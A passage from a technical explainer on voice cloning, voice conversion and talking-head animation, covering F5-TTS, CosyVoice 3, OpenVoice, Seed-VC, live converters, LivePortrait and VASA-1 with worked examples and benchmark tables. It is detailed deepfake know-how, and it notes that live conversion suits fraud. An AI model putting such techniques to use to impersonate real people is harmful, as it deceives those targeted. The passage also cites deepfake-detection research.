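With four equal steps of 0.25, the same spectrogram value might develop like this:

| Time t | Value | Predicted velocity | Where this velocity would lead by t = 1 | Value after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 2.0 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 0.25 | −0.50 | 2.8 | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 3.4 | 1.90 | 1.05 |
| 0.75 | 1.05 | 3.6 | 1.95 | 1.95 |

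As in diffusion, the first prediction is an average of many possible results, and later predictions settle near 2 as the surrounding values become clearer. The program therefore needs several steps even though each training path is straight.

Using more steps follows the path more accurately but takes longer. On one consumer graphics card, F5-TTS took 0.15 seconds to generate each second of speech with 16 steps and 0.31 seconds with 32. The extra steps reduced the word error rate only from 2.53 to 2.42 per cent, and similarity stayed at 0.66.

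The spacing of the steps also affects the quality of the speech. Chen, Niu and colleagues put more of the steps near the noisy end, using the rule t = 1 − cos(πu/2), where u goes from 0 to 1 in equal steps. With four steps, the program stops at t = 0.08, 0.29 and 0.62 instead of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. In one comparison with the same number of steps, this spacing cut the word error rate from 2.84 to 2.41 per cent and raised similarity from 0.62 to 0.66.

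The early steps of generation determine which sound goes where, and the later ones add detail. To show this, the researchers mixed a small amount of the reference recording's spectrogram into the starting noise, then had the model generate different words. The model repeated the reference's words when the steps were evenly spaced, but spoke the new text when more of the steps were near the start.

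### What stronger guidance does to a voice

F5-TTS uses the same guidance as diffusion models, but applies it to the predicted velocity. The blank condition leaves out both the text and the reference recording, and the strength w is normally 2.

Some guidance helps because it counteracts bland, averaged predictions, but too much can make the voice less like the original even as the words become clearer. Timbre depends on the balance of energy between frequency bands, and guidance distorts that balance. Suppose the person's voice should reach 2.0 in one band and 1.5 in another, while the blank prediction leads to 1.4 in both. With w = 2, guidance adds twice the difference, so a single guided prediction leads to 2.0 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.2 and 1.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.7. The gap between the bands grows from 0.5 to 1.5. The stronger contrast may make a vowel easier to recognise, but it no longer matches the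 person's voice. In practice, the network predicts again at every step and can partly correct the excess.

Chen, Niu and colleagues used a strength of 2 throughout, so their results don't show at what strength the harm begins. They also found that speech can become clearer while sounding less like the target speaker. When they removed the reference recording from a small model and left only the text, the error rate fell from 4.17 to 3.22 per cent, but similarity also fell, from 0.54 to 0.21. A voice that doesn't have to resemble anyone can use standard pronunciation, which a speech recogniser handles best.

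Classifier-free guidance runs the network twice at each step. *Towards Flow-Matching-based TTS without Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) avoids the second run by building the difference between the two predictions into the training target.

### Combining tokens and flow matching

A token model doesn't need to be given the length of the speech in advance, and playback can start before the sentence is finished, but its codes lose detail. Flow matching reproduces fine detail but, in its pure form, needs the length in advance. *CosyVoice 3* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in a system from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab trained on a million hours of speech.

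First, a language model converts the script into speech tokens, 25 for each second of audio. The program then stretches the token sequence to match a spectrogram's frame rate. A flow-matching model turns noise into that spectrogram, guided by the tokens, a speaker embedding and the reference recording's spectrogram. Finally, a vocoder converts the new spectrogram into a waveform.

The tokens come from inside a speech-understanding model. Du and colleagues placed a bottleneck halfway through it that reduces each slice of sound to a few values, each rounded to a whole number. Eight values that can each be −1, 0 or 1, for example, give 3⁸ = 6,561 possible codes. They then trained the model to transcribe the speech, identify the language and recognise the emotion using only what got through the bottleneck. The tokens therefore keep the words and much of the delivery, while the flow-matching model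 can take the timbre from the reference.

In this design, the language model bases the emotion of the speech partly on the text being spoken. When Du and colleagues cloned happy recordings, a classifier labelled 86 per cent of the results happy if the new text was also cheerful, but only 64 per cent if the text was unrelated to the emotion. For angry recordings the figures were 72 and 48 per cent. A cheerful reference recording may therefore affect the tone of a lecture on famine less than that of a cheerful script.

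The language model also controls pronunciation, which matters for lectures full of technical terms. CosyVoice 3 was trained on text in which phonetic spellings replaced some words, so a user can spell a rare name phonetically and leave the rest of the script unchanged.

IndexTTS 2.5 and the single-token version of Qwen3-TTS use the same three stages. The Index Speech Team replaced the network in the flow-matching stage with a more efficient one. This cut the stage's real-time factor from 0.081 to 0.017, and listeners slightly preferred the result.

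### Reinforcement learning after training

Ordinary training teaches a model to predict small pieces of real recordings. It never scores a complete sentence that the model has made, so the model isn't penalized for skipping a word. Reinforcement learning adds this scoring. The model generates several versions of a sentence, automated evaluators score them, and training makes the better versions more likely.

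Most of the systems here use a form of group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which compares each version only with others of the same sentence:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group

The Index Speech Team generates four versions at a time and scores them with a speech recogniser and a speaker-verification network. Suppose the scores are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. The average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.12. Dividing each score's difference from the average by the standard deviation gives advantages of roughly 1.6, 0, −0.8 and −0.8. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the first version and lowers the probability of those in the last two. GRPO usually includes a penalty that keeps the model from moving too far from its original behaviour. For IndexTTS 2.5, this training cut the English word error rate from 5.12 to 3.89 per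 cent and left similarity almost unchanged.

Du and colleagues work with speech tokens instead of audio. They train a network to predict text from the tokens, then adjust the language model so that this network assigns a higher probability to the right words. For the smaller CosyVoice 3 model, the character error rate in Korean fell from 12.8 to 4.02 per cent. But the voices became slightly less similar to the originals. In English, the larger model's error rate fell from 2.21 to 1.45 per cent, while similarity fell from 0.720 to 0.695.

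*FlowTTS-GRPO* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to the flow-matching part instead. GRPO requires the probability of each step, but the starting noise normally fixes the whole path. The method therefore adds fresh noise during two of the early steps, which makes each of them a random draw with a known probability. An earlier method, *F5R-TTS* (2025), changed the model's last layer to predict probabilities, so it couldn't start from existing open models.

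Their score combines measures of speaker similarity, word accuracy and audio quality, the last of which is rated automatically. Optimising one measure alone often made the others worse, a problem known as reward hacking. They had to divide each measure by its usual spread, because otherwise the most variable one dominated the combined score.

The results for the smaller CosyVoice 3 model show how the two stages divide the work. These are English test sentences, and the network that measured similarity was a different one from the network used in training:

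| Reinforcement learning applied to | Word error rate | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 2.42% | 0.701 |
| Language model only | 1.70% | 0.693 |
| Flow-matching model only | 2.49% | 0.743 |
| Both | 1.83% | 0.737 |

The language model largely determines whether the words are right, while the flow-matching model largely determines how closely the voice matches the original. Retraining both models achieves most of the improvement in each. In F5-TTS, which uses only flow matching, the same method reduced the error rate from 1.88 to 1.73 per cent and raised voice similarity from 0.677 to 0.705. Ten native speakers of each language compared 30 pairs of clips and preferred the retrained models for both overall quality and likeness.

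The researchers also trained F5-TTS on sentences with words deliberately repeated up to five times. Its error rate on a hard English test set fell from 36.2 to 25.6 per cent. CosyVoice 3 gained little from such sentences, because its flow-matching part receives tokens that another model has already chosen.

### How accurate and fast current systems are

Published scores are hard to compare because developers choose different sentences, recordings and versions of their models. The Index Speech Team ran several systems on the same test, the English part of CV3-Eval. Du and colleagues built this benchmark from 500 everyday recordings, some of them noisy. Each test sentence comes with its own reference recording, so every system worked from the same length of speech. The training hours and speeds below come from the developers' own reports, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

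| System | Hours of training speech | Word error rate | Speaker similarity | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVoice | – | 3.62% | 0.701 | – |
| Fish Audio S2 Pro | over 10 million | 3.83% | 0.617 | 0.195 (H200 processor) |
| IndexTTS 2.5 with reinforcement learning | about 140,000 | 3.89% | 0.678 | 0.136 before the vocoder (A10 processor) |
| CosyVoice 3, smaller model | 1 million | 4.88% | 0.742 | – |
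| Qwen3-TTS, larger model | over 5 million | 5.06% | 0.672 | 0.25 to 0.31 (processor not named) |

All three systems with a published speed generate speech at least three times as fast as it plays. IndexTTS 2.5 is slightly faster than Fish Audio S2, even though it ran on an A10, a far less powerful processor than the H200 used for Fish Audio S2. Its advantage in efficiency is therefore larger than its small lead in speed. Its language model is also much smaller.

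More training speech doesn't guarantee a closer likeness. CosyVoice 3 has the highest similarity in the table and Fish Audio S2 the lowest, though CosyVoice 3 was trained on a tenth as much data. But small differences in this table mean little. The Fish Audio Team measured a word error rate of 2.43 per cent for its own model on the same benchmark, well below the 3.83 per cent here. On another multilingual test, the team found that its model scored higher on similarity than two commercial rivals in most languages. The error rate for CosyVoice 3 in the table is close to the results that Du and colleagues got without reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning, the same model's error rate fell to 3.68 per cent.

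Word accuracy is now barely informative on the cleaner sentences of the older Seed-TTS test. A speech recogniser gets 2.14 per cent of English words wrong in the real recordings, compared with 0.99 per cent in speech generated by Fish Audio S2 and 1.24 per cent in speech from the best Qwen3-TTS model.

The systems differ more on longer scripts. On passages of up to about three minutes, the Fish Audio Team measured English error rates of 4.38 per cent for its own model, 7.69 for Qwen3-TTS and 28.0 for Microsoft's VibeVoice. Hu and colleagues got much better results for Qwen3-TTS on their own long texts, using a version fine-tuned on one speaker. In their tests the single-token design did best, with about 1.5 per cent of Chinese characters wrong against 2.4 for the 16-token design, although the 16-token design is more accurate on short sentences. A developer who wants to generate lectures would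 need to test both designs on scripts of realistic length.

*Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) describes a successor that ranked first in blind listening comparisons on a public leaderboard in July 2026, in a statistical tie with Simba 3.2. The leaderboard compares the voices companies supply with their products, so it measures how good the speech sounds, not how well a system copies a new person's voice.

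### Designs without a spectrogram or a fixed order

Some recent models drop parts of this process. *BareWave* (2026) generates speech by applying flow matching directly to the waveform, without a spectrogram, tokens or vocoder. This avoids losing detail between stages, but the network has to handle far more numbers. BareWave performs comparably to strong spectrogram-based models, but it has 984 million parameters and needs more computation than the models it was compared with.

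OmniVoice also generates tokens, but it fills in many positions at once rather than working from left to right. It is a diffusion language model, which starts with every position blank and fills them in over several rounds. In the Index Speech Team's test, it made the fewest errors in English, with only 0.8 billion parameters. In Arabic it got 17.9 per cent of words wrong, compared with 14.2 per cent for Fish Audio S2 Pro and 13.6 per cent for IndexTTS 2.5.

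## How the voice in existing speech is changed

Voice conversion software takes a source recording of someone speaking the words, instead of a script, and a reference recording of the person to imitate. It keeps the words and timing of the source, and usually the intonation, but replaces the timbre with that of the reference speaker. If a colleague reads the lecturer's script aloud, the software can make the reading sound like the lecturer while keeping the colleague's pauses and emphasis.

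Researchers do not agree on what a converter should keep. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) points out that this depends on what the converted speech is for, which few papers state. Intonation is awkward because the rise and fall of pitch is part of the sentence, while the overall pitch is part of the speaker's voice. Most systems that preserve intonation copy the length of each speech sound and shift the pitch into the target speaker's range. If the colleague's voice averages 120 Hz and the lecturer's 200 Hz, the converter can multiply every pitch by 200/120. A rise from 120 to 150 Hz then becomes a rise from 200 to 250 Hz, which is the same musical interval. There is no such simple rule for accent, and King notes that nearly all published work ignores it.

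### OpenVoice

A voice-cloning system can use conversion as its second stage. Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built such a system in *OpenVoice* for a task they called "instant voice cloning". First, a base speaker model, a text-to-speech system with its own fixed voice, reads the script with the emotion, accent, rhythm, pauses and intonation that the user chooses. A converter then removes the base voice's timbre, which the researchers call tone colour, and adds the timbre of the reference recording.

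The converter encodes the base speech as a sequence of features. A separate network, the tone colour extractor, reduces the base speech and the reference recording to one speaker embedding each. A network called a normalising flow then runs forwards with the base voice's embedding to remove the base timbre, and backwards with the reference voice's embedding to add the new one. Finally, a decoder turns the features into a waveform.

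A normalising flow is a chain of calculations that the program can undo exactly. It typically consists of coupling layers, each of which splits the features into two halves, y₁ and y₂. The layer leaves y₁ unchanged and feeds it, with the speaker embedding e, to a small network N. This network calculates a scale s and a shift b for the other half:

s, b = N(y₁, e)

z₂ = (y₂ − b) ÷ s

To go back, the program calculates s and b again from y₁ and reverses the arithmetic:

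y₂ = s · z₂ + b

The program never has to run N backwards, so N can be any kind of network. *Affective social anthropomorphic intelligent system* (2023) explains this for Flowtron, a speech generator from Nvidia. The next layer changes the half that this one left unchanged.

Suppose y₂ is 7, and the base voice's embedding gives s = 2 and b = 3. Then z₂ is (7 − 3) ÷ 2 = 2. Reversing the calculation with the same embedding gives 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, the original value. If the target's embedding gives s = 1.5 and b = 1, reversing the calculation with that embedding gives 1.5 × 2 + 1 = 4, which goes into the speech in the target's voice.

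The flow could in principle remove anything, so it has to be trained to remove timbre. Qin and colleagues converted the text of each training recording into phonemes, the individual speech sounds, and aligned them with the audio. The loss pushes the flow's output towards features calculated from those phonemes, which contain no information about the speaker. The flow receives a speaker embedding but no description of the style, so it can most easily remove what the embedding describes.

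*Creating New Voices using Normalizing Flows* (2023), which uses a flow for both text-to-speech and conversion, describes the result of the forward run as a lossless representation of the input. This helps preserve the pauses and emphasis of the base speech, but any part of the base voice that the embedding fails to describe can also pass through to the output. Conversely, if the embedding picks up some of the emotion in a sentence, the flow may remove it along with the timbre. Qin and colleagues found that conversion sometimes neutralised the emotion slightly.

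Separating style from timbre lets the user choose them independently. Even if the lecturer's welcome message is cheerful, the base speaker can read a lecture on famine in a sombre style. The user can also choose the language independently, because the base speaker handles the pronunciation and the reference recording supplies only the timbre. MyShell's *OpenVoice V2* (2024) supports six languages and is free for commercial use. The base speaker can also be a person reading aloud, in which case the system does ordinary voice conversion. The system takes 85 milliseconds to generate a second of speech.

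OpenVoice can't copy a lecturer's rhythm or accent. The cloned voice of a lecturer with a Scottish accent would have the lecturer's timbre but the base speaker's accent, pauses and stress.

### Timbre leakage

Many other converters pair an encoder, often borrowed from a speech recogniser, with a decoder that adds the target's voice. A written transcript would remove the source speaker's timbre, but it would also remove the delivery and carry over any words the recogniser got wrong. Developers therefore take features from inside the recogniser, before it outputs words. These features keep the timing and the details of pronunciation, but also traces of the source speaker's voice. If the traces reach the output, it still partly resembles the source speaker, a problem called timbre leakage. Stronger compression of the features removes more of the timbre, but also loses details that distinguish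 one word from another.

Ordinary training makes leakage worse. Recordings of two people saying the same thing with the same timing are rare, so developers usually train a converter to split a single recording into features and rebuild it from them. Any timbre left in the features helps the model during training, because it is rebuilding the same speaker's voice. When someone uses the converter to produce another person's voice, the leftover timbre makes the output sound more like the original speaker.

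Liu (2024), in *Zero-Shot Voice Conversion with Diffusion Transformers*, describes Seed-VC, which uses OpenVoice V2 to change the voice in each training recording before extracting features from it. Seed-VC must then rebuild the original recording from those features. Any timbre left in them belongs to the wrong voice, so the model learns to ignore it.

Seed-VC takes the target speaker's timbre from a reference recording. It uses a diffusion transformer that learns to fill gaps in mel spectrograms by flow matching, as F5-TTS does. During conversion, the transformer receives the whole reference recording and a speaker embedding, while OpenVoice's converter receives only the embedding.

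Liu converted 100 audiobook recordings into eight voices that were new to Seed-VC. The quality score comes from a network that predicts how listeners would rate the sound.

| System | Speaker similarity | Word error rate | Predicted quality (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVoice | 0.755 | 15.46% | 3.27 |
| CosyVoice | 0.844 | 18.98% | 3.21 |
| Seed-VC, speaker embedding only | 0.795 | 11.98% | 3.05 |
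| Seed-VC, full reference recording | 0.868 | 11.99% | 3.11 |

The speech recogniser got 8.02 per cent of words wrong even in the original recordings, so conversion with Seed-VC added about four percentage points. Using the full reference raised the likeness considerably without adding errors. The comparison includes no version of Seed-VC trained without the altered voices, so it doesn't show how much training on them reduced leakage.

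Later measurements suggest that a lot of leakage remained. In *Zero-VC*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared converted speech with recordings of the person speaking (the source) and the person being imitated (the target). By their measure, speech from a small version of Seed-VC was almost as similar to the source (0.402) as to the target (0.415). Their own system replaces the voice changer used in training with an anonymiser, which disguises a speaker while trying to keep the words and intonation. It scored 0.171 for similarity to the source and 0.521 for similarity to the target.

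The improvement came with more word errors. The anonymised training recordings had a word error rate of 8.33 per cent, against 4.45 per cent for recordings altered by Seed-VC's method. When Li, Fang and colleagues trained otherwise identical converters on the two sets, the error rates were 3.82 and 2.67 per cent respectively.

Leakage can also reveal whose speech was converted. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expose Your Disguise*, trained a network to separate the traces of the source speaker from those of the target and the conversion software. It identified the source speaker with up to 91 per cent accuracy in tests on seven conversion methods. Investigators would still need a recording of the source speaker in their database to name that person.

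### Converting a voice live

A live converter works on short chunks of speech because it can't wait for the end of a sentence. Its delay is the time spent collecting enough speech plus the time spent processing it. Processing a chunk must take less time than the chunk lasts, or the converter falls further behind with each one.

*X-VC* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a converter that outputs 120 milliseconds of speech at a time. Before processing each chunk, it also collects the next 120 milliseconds. It blends the first 20 into the following chunk to smooth the join and uses the other 100 as context for how the current sound continues. It fills the rest of a 2.4-second window with earlier speech. Collecting the new speech takes 240 milliseconds and processing takes 58 on a consumer graphics card, so the total delay is about 0.3 seconds.

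X-VC is fast because it converts each chunk of speech in a single pass. A neural codec compresses the speech into features, a transformer changes them to match the target voice, and the codec turns them back into sound. The transformer uses a speaker embedding and the reference recording's mel spectrogram, which the program prepares before the conversation starts. To train it, Zheng and colleagues used Seed-VC to make about 20,000 hours of converted speech, which gave them pairs of recordings with the same words in different voices.

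They compared live systems on Chinese speech, using the smallest version of Seed-VC:

| System | Collecting speech | Processing | Total delay | Error rate | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VC | 240 ms | 58 ms | 298 ms | 2.65% | 0.72 |
| MeanVC | 250 ms | 32 ms | 282 ms | 4.89% | 0.72 |
| Seed-VC | 380 ms | 121 ms | 501 ms | 3.36% | 0.60 |

Working in chunks on English speech, X-VC had an error rate of 3.14 per cent and a similarity of 0.62, against 3.31 per cent and 0.40 for Seed-VC. Fifteen listeners also rated X-VC's voices closer to the target, at 3.98 out of 5 in English, compared with 3.56 for Seed-VC. With the whole English recording available, X-VC's similarity was only slightly higher, at 0.63, and its error rate was 2.83 per cent.

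Shorter delays are possible. King cites published figures of 50 milliseconds for DualVC 3 and 71 for StreamVC. Zero-VC collects 20 milliseconds of speech at a time, uses none of the speech that follows, and can run on an ordinary server processor without a graphics card. It seems able to work without future speech because its training data were anonymised. Giving the model up to 80 milliseconds of future speech improved its results by less than 3 per cent, while a version trained without anonymisation gained more than 12 per cent. Zero-VC's scores for similarity to the target voice can't be compared with X-VC's, because the two research teams got different scores for the same small version of Seed-VC, 0.415 and 0.56.

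A short delay also limits what a converter can change. King explains that live systems mostly copy the speaker's timing and shift the pitch, because they receive too little of the upcoming speech to generate a new delivery. *StyleStream 2.0* (Liu, Lee and Anumanchipalli, 2026) goes further, replacing the accent and emotion as well as the timbre. During training, its encoder has to transcribe speech through a bottleneck of only 45 codes, which leaves little room for anything but the words. The accent and emotion then come from the reference recording.

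StyleStream 2.0 collects a 300-millisecond chunk of speech and the 80 milliseconds after it, then processes them in 141 milliseconds, so its delay is about 0.52 seconds. Its word error rate is 12.0 per cent, compared with 7.0 per cent when it has the whole recording. The error rate rises to 14.0 per cent with 160-millisecond chunks and falls to 10.9 per cent with 600-millisecond chunks. With 300-millisecond chunks, it was 19.5 per cent before the researchers trained the model to continue from its own imperfect earlier output.

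### Conversion compared with text-to-speech

In voice conversion, a person provides the emotion and emphasis, which a text-to-speech system has to work out from the script and the reference recording. The person can also react to what someone else has just said. For example, a colleague could answer students' questions in the lecturer's voice, in a tone that suits each answer. The same ability makes live conversion useful for fraud, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

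A live system can also transcribe speech and speak the words again with text-to-speech, but this loses much of the delivery. *Toward Complete Speaker Anonymization* (2026) tested such a system, which hides the speaker's identity and removes personal details. Its median delay was 711 milliseconds, nearly all of it from speech recognition, and its output typically lasted a third longer than the original speech. A classifier's score for recognising the speaker's emotion fell from 71 to 29 per cent. Two other anonymisers in the same test scored about 30 per cent, so the use of text may not be the only cause.

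Voice conversion takes more human work than text-to-speech. Someone has to perform every minute of a one-hour lecture, while a fast text-to-speech system can generate it from the script in under ten minutes. Unless the performer can imitate how the lecturer paces a sentence, students who know the lecturer well may also notice that the way of speaking is wrong, even though the voice is right.

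## How facial movement is separated from identity

Many talking-head systems separate what a face looks like from how it moves, just as voice converters separate words from timbre. The appearance comes from a portrait, and the movement comes from an audio track or a driving video, a recording of another person (the driver) whose expressions and head movements the software copies.

### Why movement comes before pixels

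Ditto represents the movement in each frame with 265 numbers, while a colour frame of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 values, about 3,000 times as many. For the 1,500 frames of the lecturer's one-minute video, that makes 397,500 numbers for the movement, compared with about 1.18 billion pixel values.

Diffusion models benefit most from separating movement from identity. If the network generates only movement, it processes little data at each of its repeated steps, and the renderer draws each frame just once. *VASA-1* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft system that divides the work this way. Its motion generator has about 29 million parameters and takes 50 steps, while the larger face model, with about 200 million parameters, draws each frame in a single pass.

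The saving is smaller than 3,000 times when compared with most other diffusion systems, because they work in a latent space instead of on pixels. A common latent space for images still uses 16,384 numbers for a frame of this size, about 60 times as many as Ditto.

A description of movement that leaves out appearance also works with any portrait. *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* (2026) uses the same separation to protect privacy. Its software replaces the face in a video with an invented one, then transfers the original head movements and expressions to the new face.

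### The keypoint equation

Ditto takes its motion space from *LivePortrait* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a system from the Chinese company Kuaishou. LivePortrait builds on a design for video calls from *One-Shot Free-View Neural Talking-Head Synthesis for Video Conferencing* (Wang, Mallya and Liu, 2021). In that design, the sender's computer transmits one photograph and then only the movement, as 66 numbers a frame, and the receiver's computer redraws the face. A version that sent fewer numbers when it could used about a tenth as much data as ordinary compressed video of similar quality.

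Both systems place points on the face in three dimensions, 20 in the original design and 21 in LivePortrait. The network learns where to place the points during training, so they needn't match the landmarks a person would pick, such as the corners of the eyes. The canonical keypoints are the positions of these points when the person looks straight ahead with a neutral expression, and they record the shape of the face. In Wang and colleagues' tests, these keypoints stayed similar across pictures of one person in different poses but differed between people in the same pose.

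LivePortrait calculates where the points should be in a frame with this equation:

x = s · (x_c R + δ) + t

Here x_c is the set of canonical keypoints and R is the head's rotation. The expression offsets δ move each point away from its neutral position, s scales the face, and t shifts it within the picture.

Suppose one keypoint lies on the lower lip. The head turns by about 11.5 degrees and the mouth opens, which lowers this point by 0.10. The face has a scale of 1.2 and sits 0.10 above the centre of the picture:

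| Step | Sideways | Up | Towards the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical keypoint | 0 | −0.40 | 0.50 |
| Turn the head | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.49 |
| Add the expression offset | 0.10 | −0.50 | 0.49 |
| Multiply by the scale | 0.12 | −0.60 | 0.59 |
| Add the shift | 0.12 | −0.50 | 0.59 |

If the photograph shows the same face at the same scale and position, looking straight ahead with the mouth closed, the point starts at (0, −0.38, 0.60), so it has to move 0.12 sideways and 0.12 down. A point on the forehead would also turn with the head, but opening the mouth would hardly move it.

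The 21 points need 63 expression offsets, the shift needs three numbers, and the scale needs one. Ditto stores each of the three head angles as 66 scores, one for each narrow range of angles, which adds 198 numbers and brings the total to 265. With one number per angle, the total would be 70.

Guo and colleagues included the scale because, without it, the network tended to record changes in face size as changes of expression. They also added the offset after the rotation, so, unlike a real jaw, it doesn't turn with the head. Adding it before the rotation made the learned expressions too flexible, and the skin texture flickered when one person's movements drove another person's face.

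To animate a portrait, the program keeps the portrait's own canonical keypoints and takes the movement from the driver. LivePortrait copies only how the driver's expression has changed since the first frame:

new offset = portrait's offset + driver's current offset − driver's first offset

Suppose a driver's lips are slightly apart at rest in the first frame, with an offset of 0.03 that rises to 0.10 during a vowel. If the portrait's offset is 0.01, its offset during the vowel becomes 0.01 + 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.08. Subtracting the first frame's offset removes the driver's resting expression. But if the driver is smiling in that frame, the program treats the smile as neutral, and the portrait may start to frown when the smile fades.

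### How the renderer moves the photograph

The renderer doesn't move the pixels directly. A network first turns the portrait into a three-dimensional grid of features, which are numbers describing the appearance at each location. For every keypoint, the program then computes a flow, which gives the movement of every location if the whole face moved with that point. Each flow is accurate only near its own keypoint, so another network chooses how much weight to give each one at each location:

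movement = m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + … + m_K w_K

The w values are the flows and the m values are their weights. For example, suppose the lower lip moves down by 0.12 and a point on the cheek moves down by 0.04. If a spot on the chin has weights of 0.75 for the lip and 0.25 for the cheek, it moves down by 0.75 × 0.12 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.10.

Finally, a decoder turns the rearranged features into an image and fills in whatever the photograph doesn't show. If the lecturer's mouth is closed in the photograph, the decoder draws teeth based on the faces in its training data, so they may look different from the lecturer's own. LivePortrait's training data contained 69 million video frames of about 18,900 people. On a powerful consumer graphics card, LivePortrait makes a frame in 12.8 milliseconds, or the lecturer's whole minute in about 19 seconds.

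LivePortrait animates only a crop around the face, then pastes it back into the full photograph. If the person in the driving video leans to one side, the shoulders inside the crop could stop lining up with the body outside it. A small network called the stitching module therefore adjusts the keypoints to keep the shoulders in place.

### VASA-1's learned codes

VASA-1 keeps a three-dimensional description of appearance but does not use keypoints. Its encoders turn a picture of a face into four parts:

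- an appearance volume, which records what the face looks like in a neutral, forward-facing position
- an identity code, which describes the person
- a pose code for the position of the head
- a facial dynamics code for everything else that moves, including the lips, gaze and eyelids

The design builds on *MegaPortraits* (Drobyshev, Chelishev and colleagues, 2022), a system from Samsung researchers and others that uses two warps. The first removes the portrait's own pose and expression from the appearance volume, and the second applies the new ones. The program then flattens the result into two dimensions, and a decoder draws the picture. Training determines what each number in the expression code means, without anyone deciding in advance.

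This freedom allows details of appearance to leak into the motion code. As with the keypoint systems, training takes two frames from one video and rebuilds the second using the appearance from the first and the movement from the second. Because the second frame is both an input and the correct answer, the network can rebuild it more accurately by encoding some of its appearance along with the movement. Timbre leakage in voice conversion has much the same cause. When the movement later comes from someone else, the driver's hair, beard, sunglasses or lighting can appear on the portrait.

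Drobyshev and colleagues countered this by using the same driver to animate a portrait from a different video, then extracting the motion code from the result. Training pulls this code towards the driver's and pushes it away from the code of an unrelated frame. Two people making the same movement should then have similar codes, even if they look nothing alike.

Xu and colleagues found that losses adapted from MegaPortraits still left the parts poorly separated, and added two more. One swaps codes between frames i and j of the same video. The decoder D makes two pictures:

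A = D(appearanceⱼ, identityⱼ, poseᵢ, dynamicsⱼ)

B = D(appearanceᵢ, identityᵢ, poseᵢ, dynamicsⱼ)

Picture A is frame j changed to have the head pose of frame i, and picture B is frame i changed to have the facial expression of frame j. Both should show the same person with the pose from i and the expression from j, so the training loss measures any difference between them.

Suppose the person glances sideways in frame i and looks straight ahead in frame j. If the dynamics code fails to record the glance, the first warp can't remove it from the appearance volume of frame i. The glance then appears in picture B but not in picture A. Training reduces the pixel differences between the two pictures by making the dynamics code account for the glance. Without this loss, the system had trouble copying side glances and lopsided mouths, which often occur with particular head positions.

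The other loss uses a portrait of one person and movement from another. No real picture shows the first person making exactly those movements, so the program has nothing to compare the result with pixel by pixel. Instead, a face-recognition network turns the portrait and the animated face into embeddings, and training raises the cosine similarity between them. In 5,400 tests with movement from other people, this loss raised the average similarity from 0.72 to 0.80. Training had rewarded much the same measure, so viewers may not notice a similar improvement.

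VASA-1's motion codes can also drive other renderers. *VASA-3D* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses them to animate a three-dimensional head model made from one photograph.

### Direct control and gaze

The keypoint design lets a developer change one movement without running the motion generator again. Li and colleagues matched individual numbers in Ditto's expression offsets to parts of the face. For example, number 34 moves the right eye and number 58 moves the jaw. If the lecturer's mouth opens too wide throughout a video, the developer can reduce the jaw value in every frame.

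Gaze has to be corrected for head movement. If the eyes turn with the head, a lecturer who looks into the camera in the photograph will look past it during every turn. Ditto shifts the eye values to compensate. When the head turns 10 degrees to the left, the eyes have to turn 10 degrees to the right relative to the head to keep looking at the viewer.

LivePortrait uses two more small networks to control the eyes and lips. The user gives a number, normally between 0 and 0.8, for how far the eyes or lips should open, and the network computes the keypoint changes. When a driver with small eyes animates a portrait with large ones, the copied blink may be too small to close the eyelids, so the eye network also scales the movement to the portrait's eyes.

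No number in VASA-1's facial dynamics code is known to control the jaw. Users instead give the motion generator a gaze direction, a distance from the camera or a change in emotion. In tests, the gaze differed from the requested direction by 5.3 degrees on average. These controls suit broad instructions, but keypoints make it easier to correct a single lip movement.

### Expressiveness

A small set of keypoints can miss subtle movements. Guo and colleagues found that faces animated with the original keypoint system could barely wink, and their eyes always pointed the same way as the head. They used ten landmarks on the eyes and lips to guide the keypoints during training. With this and their other changes, the average gaze error in rebuilt videos fell from 10.8 to 7.1 degrees on one test set.

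VASA-1's dynamics code can record any movement that helps the decoder reproduce a face, including movements that no developer has labeled. Xu and colleagues chose learned codes because they considered keypoints and standard 3D face models too limited in expression or accuracy. However, they compared VASA-1 only with older audio-driven systems, which tested the motion generators and the face representations together. These comparisons don't show that VASA-1's codes are more expressive than LivePortrait's improved keypoints.

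### Leakage of identity

Both designs can leak the driver's identity. In *FixTalk*, Tan, Gong and colleagues (2025) tested this on EDTalk, a fast system that uses learned codes. They used one driving image to animate two portraits, one of the driver and one of someone else. The other person's face took on the driver's movement, but its shape also shifted towards the driver's. By replacing the network's intermediate results one at a time, the researchers traced most of the leakage to features from a single layer.

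When both images showed the same person, leakage improved the result, because the driving image supplied correct details that the portrait lacked. Tests that rebuild a video from its own first frame can therefore reward leakage. Tests with a different driver are more informative about identity, but they need a measure of movement too, since a system that hardly moves the portrait will also preserve its identity. Guo and colleagues' results show this trade-off:

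| System, with a different person as driver | Identity similarity (higher is better) | Expression error | Head-pose error | Gaze error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original keypoint system | 0.369 | 0.829 | 0.056 | 20.3° |
| X-Portrait, a diffusion system | 0.584 | 0.839 | 0.107 | 20.9° |
| LivePortrait | 0.391 | 0.677 | 0.033 | 14.8° |

X-Portrait preserved identity best but followed the head movements in the driving video least accurately. LivePortrait improved on the original keypoint system on every measure. Its similarity score of 0.391 can't be compared with VASA-1's 0.80, because the two tests used different portraits and driving videos.

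Tan and colleagues reduced leakage partly by adding a loss to training:

L = max(0, cos(z₁, z₂) − ξ)

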